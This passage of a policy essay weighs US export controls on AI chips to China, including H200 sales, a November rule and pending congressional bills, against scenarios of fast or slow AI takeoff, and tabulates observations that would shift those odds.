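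Congress was considering further limits in early December. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* lists bills to track chips, give Congress more say over export rules, and press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China or servicing them there. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures will pass at up to 65%.

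The H200 policy makes most sense if takeoff is slow. Selling older chips brings in money and may keep customers away from Huawei, and an 18-month gap in chips leaves some margin if the contest lasts for decades. If takeoff might begin in 2028 and finish within months, allowing China half as many H200s as American customers buy looks reckless. The November rule makes sense if Chinese companies can't make up for a shortage of chips by copying. It can also make sense if takeoff is slow, because a country also needs chips to use AI in its economy.

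The wording of the rule does not show what the government expects either. It refers to "super intelligence" chips, but "super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The White House says Trump and Xi agreed to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Politics explains the tightening of controls better than new evidence about takeoff does. The bills gained support after reports in October linked Jensen Huang to a suspected Chinese spy. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero attributes the latest curbs to divisions within the administration. China threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting several critical minerals to the United States was due to expire in late November. So the controls already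 strain relations with China, even if nobody believes a takeoff is near.

The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* notes that the bills would turn controls from a presidential bargaining chip into law. That would make it harder for a president to allow sales of chips that no later president could recover, but also harder to offer China looser controls in return for inspections or a joint slowdown. A law that let Congress relax the limits as part of a verified agreement would restrict those sales while still allowing such an offer.

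### What should change the odds

Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to watch how fast the best models improve, how quickly others reproduce them, and where China invests. A good indicator has to be much more likely before one kind of takeoff than before the other. If a government puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 20% and then sees something three times as likely before a fast takeoff as before a slow one, it should raise its estimate to 43%. If the observation is only 1.2 times as likely, the estimate should rise to just 23%. With the invented payoffs and a 30% risk of conflict, only the stronger evidence would justify keeping the lead.

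Rising benchmark scores are weak evidence, because people who expect a slow takeoff also expect models to improve. These observations would be more informative:

| Observation | What it makes more likely | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research speeds up much more than growth in chips and staff can explain | A fast takeoff | The gains may come from one narrow area |
| Companies find that extra automated researchers help even without extra chips for experiments | A fast takeoff | Small experiments may not predict results in large models |
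| One company stays ahead through several releases, and its lead grows | A fast takeoff in which copying is hard | Rivals may be holding back their best models |
| AI automates most research tasks, but discoveries come no faster | A slow takeoff | A few remaining bottlenecks may disappear suddenly |
| Chinese companies match new American models sooner despite having fewer chips | Easy copying | They may have trained for the tests, or have hidden chips |
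| China gathers its chips into one project | A Chinese race for the best models | It may only be using scarce chips more efficiently |

China's reluctance to buy H200s is some evidence that it wasn't treating the race as an emergency. A government that expected a long contest and wanted its own chip industry would also be reluctant, so this is better evidence of Beijing's expectations than of how fast takeoff will be.

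The November rule may eventually provide weak evidence of how much chips matter. If it adds only one to three months to America's lead, the change could be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between releases, since Epoch AI found gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. It would be even harder to detect if American companies delayed models for safety. Researchers would learn more by tracking how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how much they ration access to their models, if the companies published those figures.

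Some evidence will probably come too late. CSIS warns that the United States may discover major Chinese advances only one to two years after they happen. A government could still adjust its policy after that delay if takeoff were slow, but a fast takeoff might already be over. Inspectors, secure data centres and working contacts with the rival would therefore have to be in place while a fast takeoff still looked unlikely.
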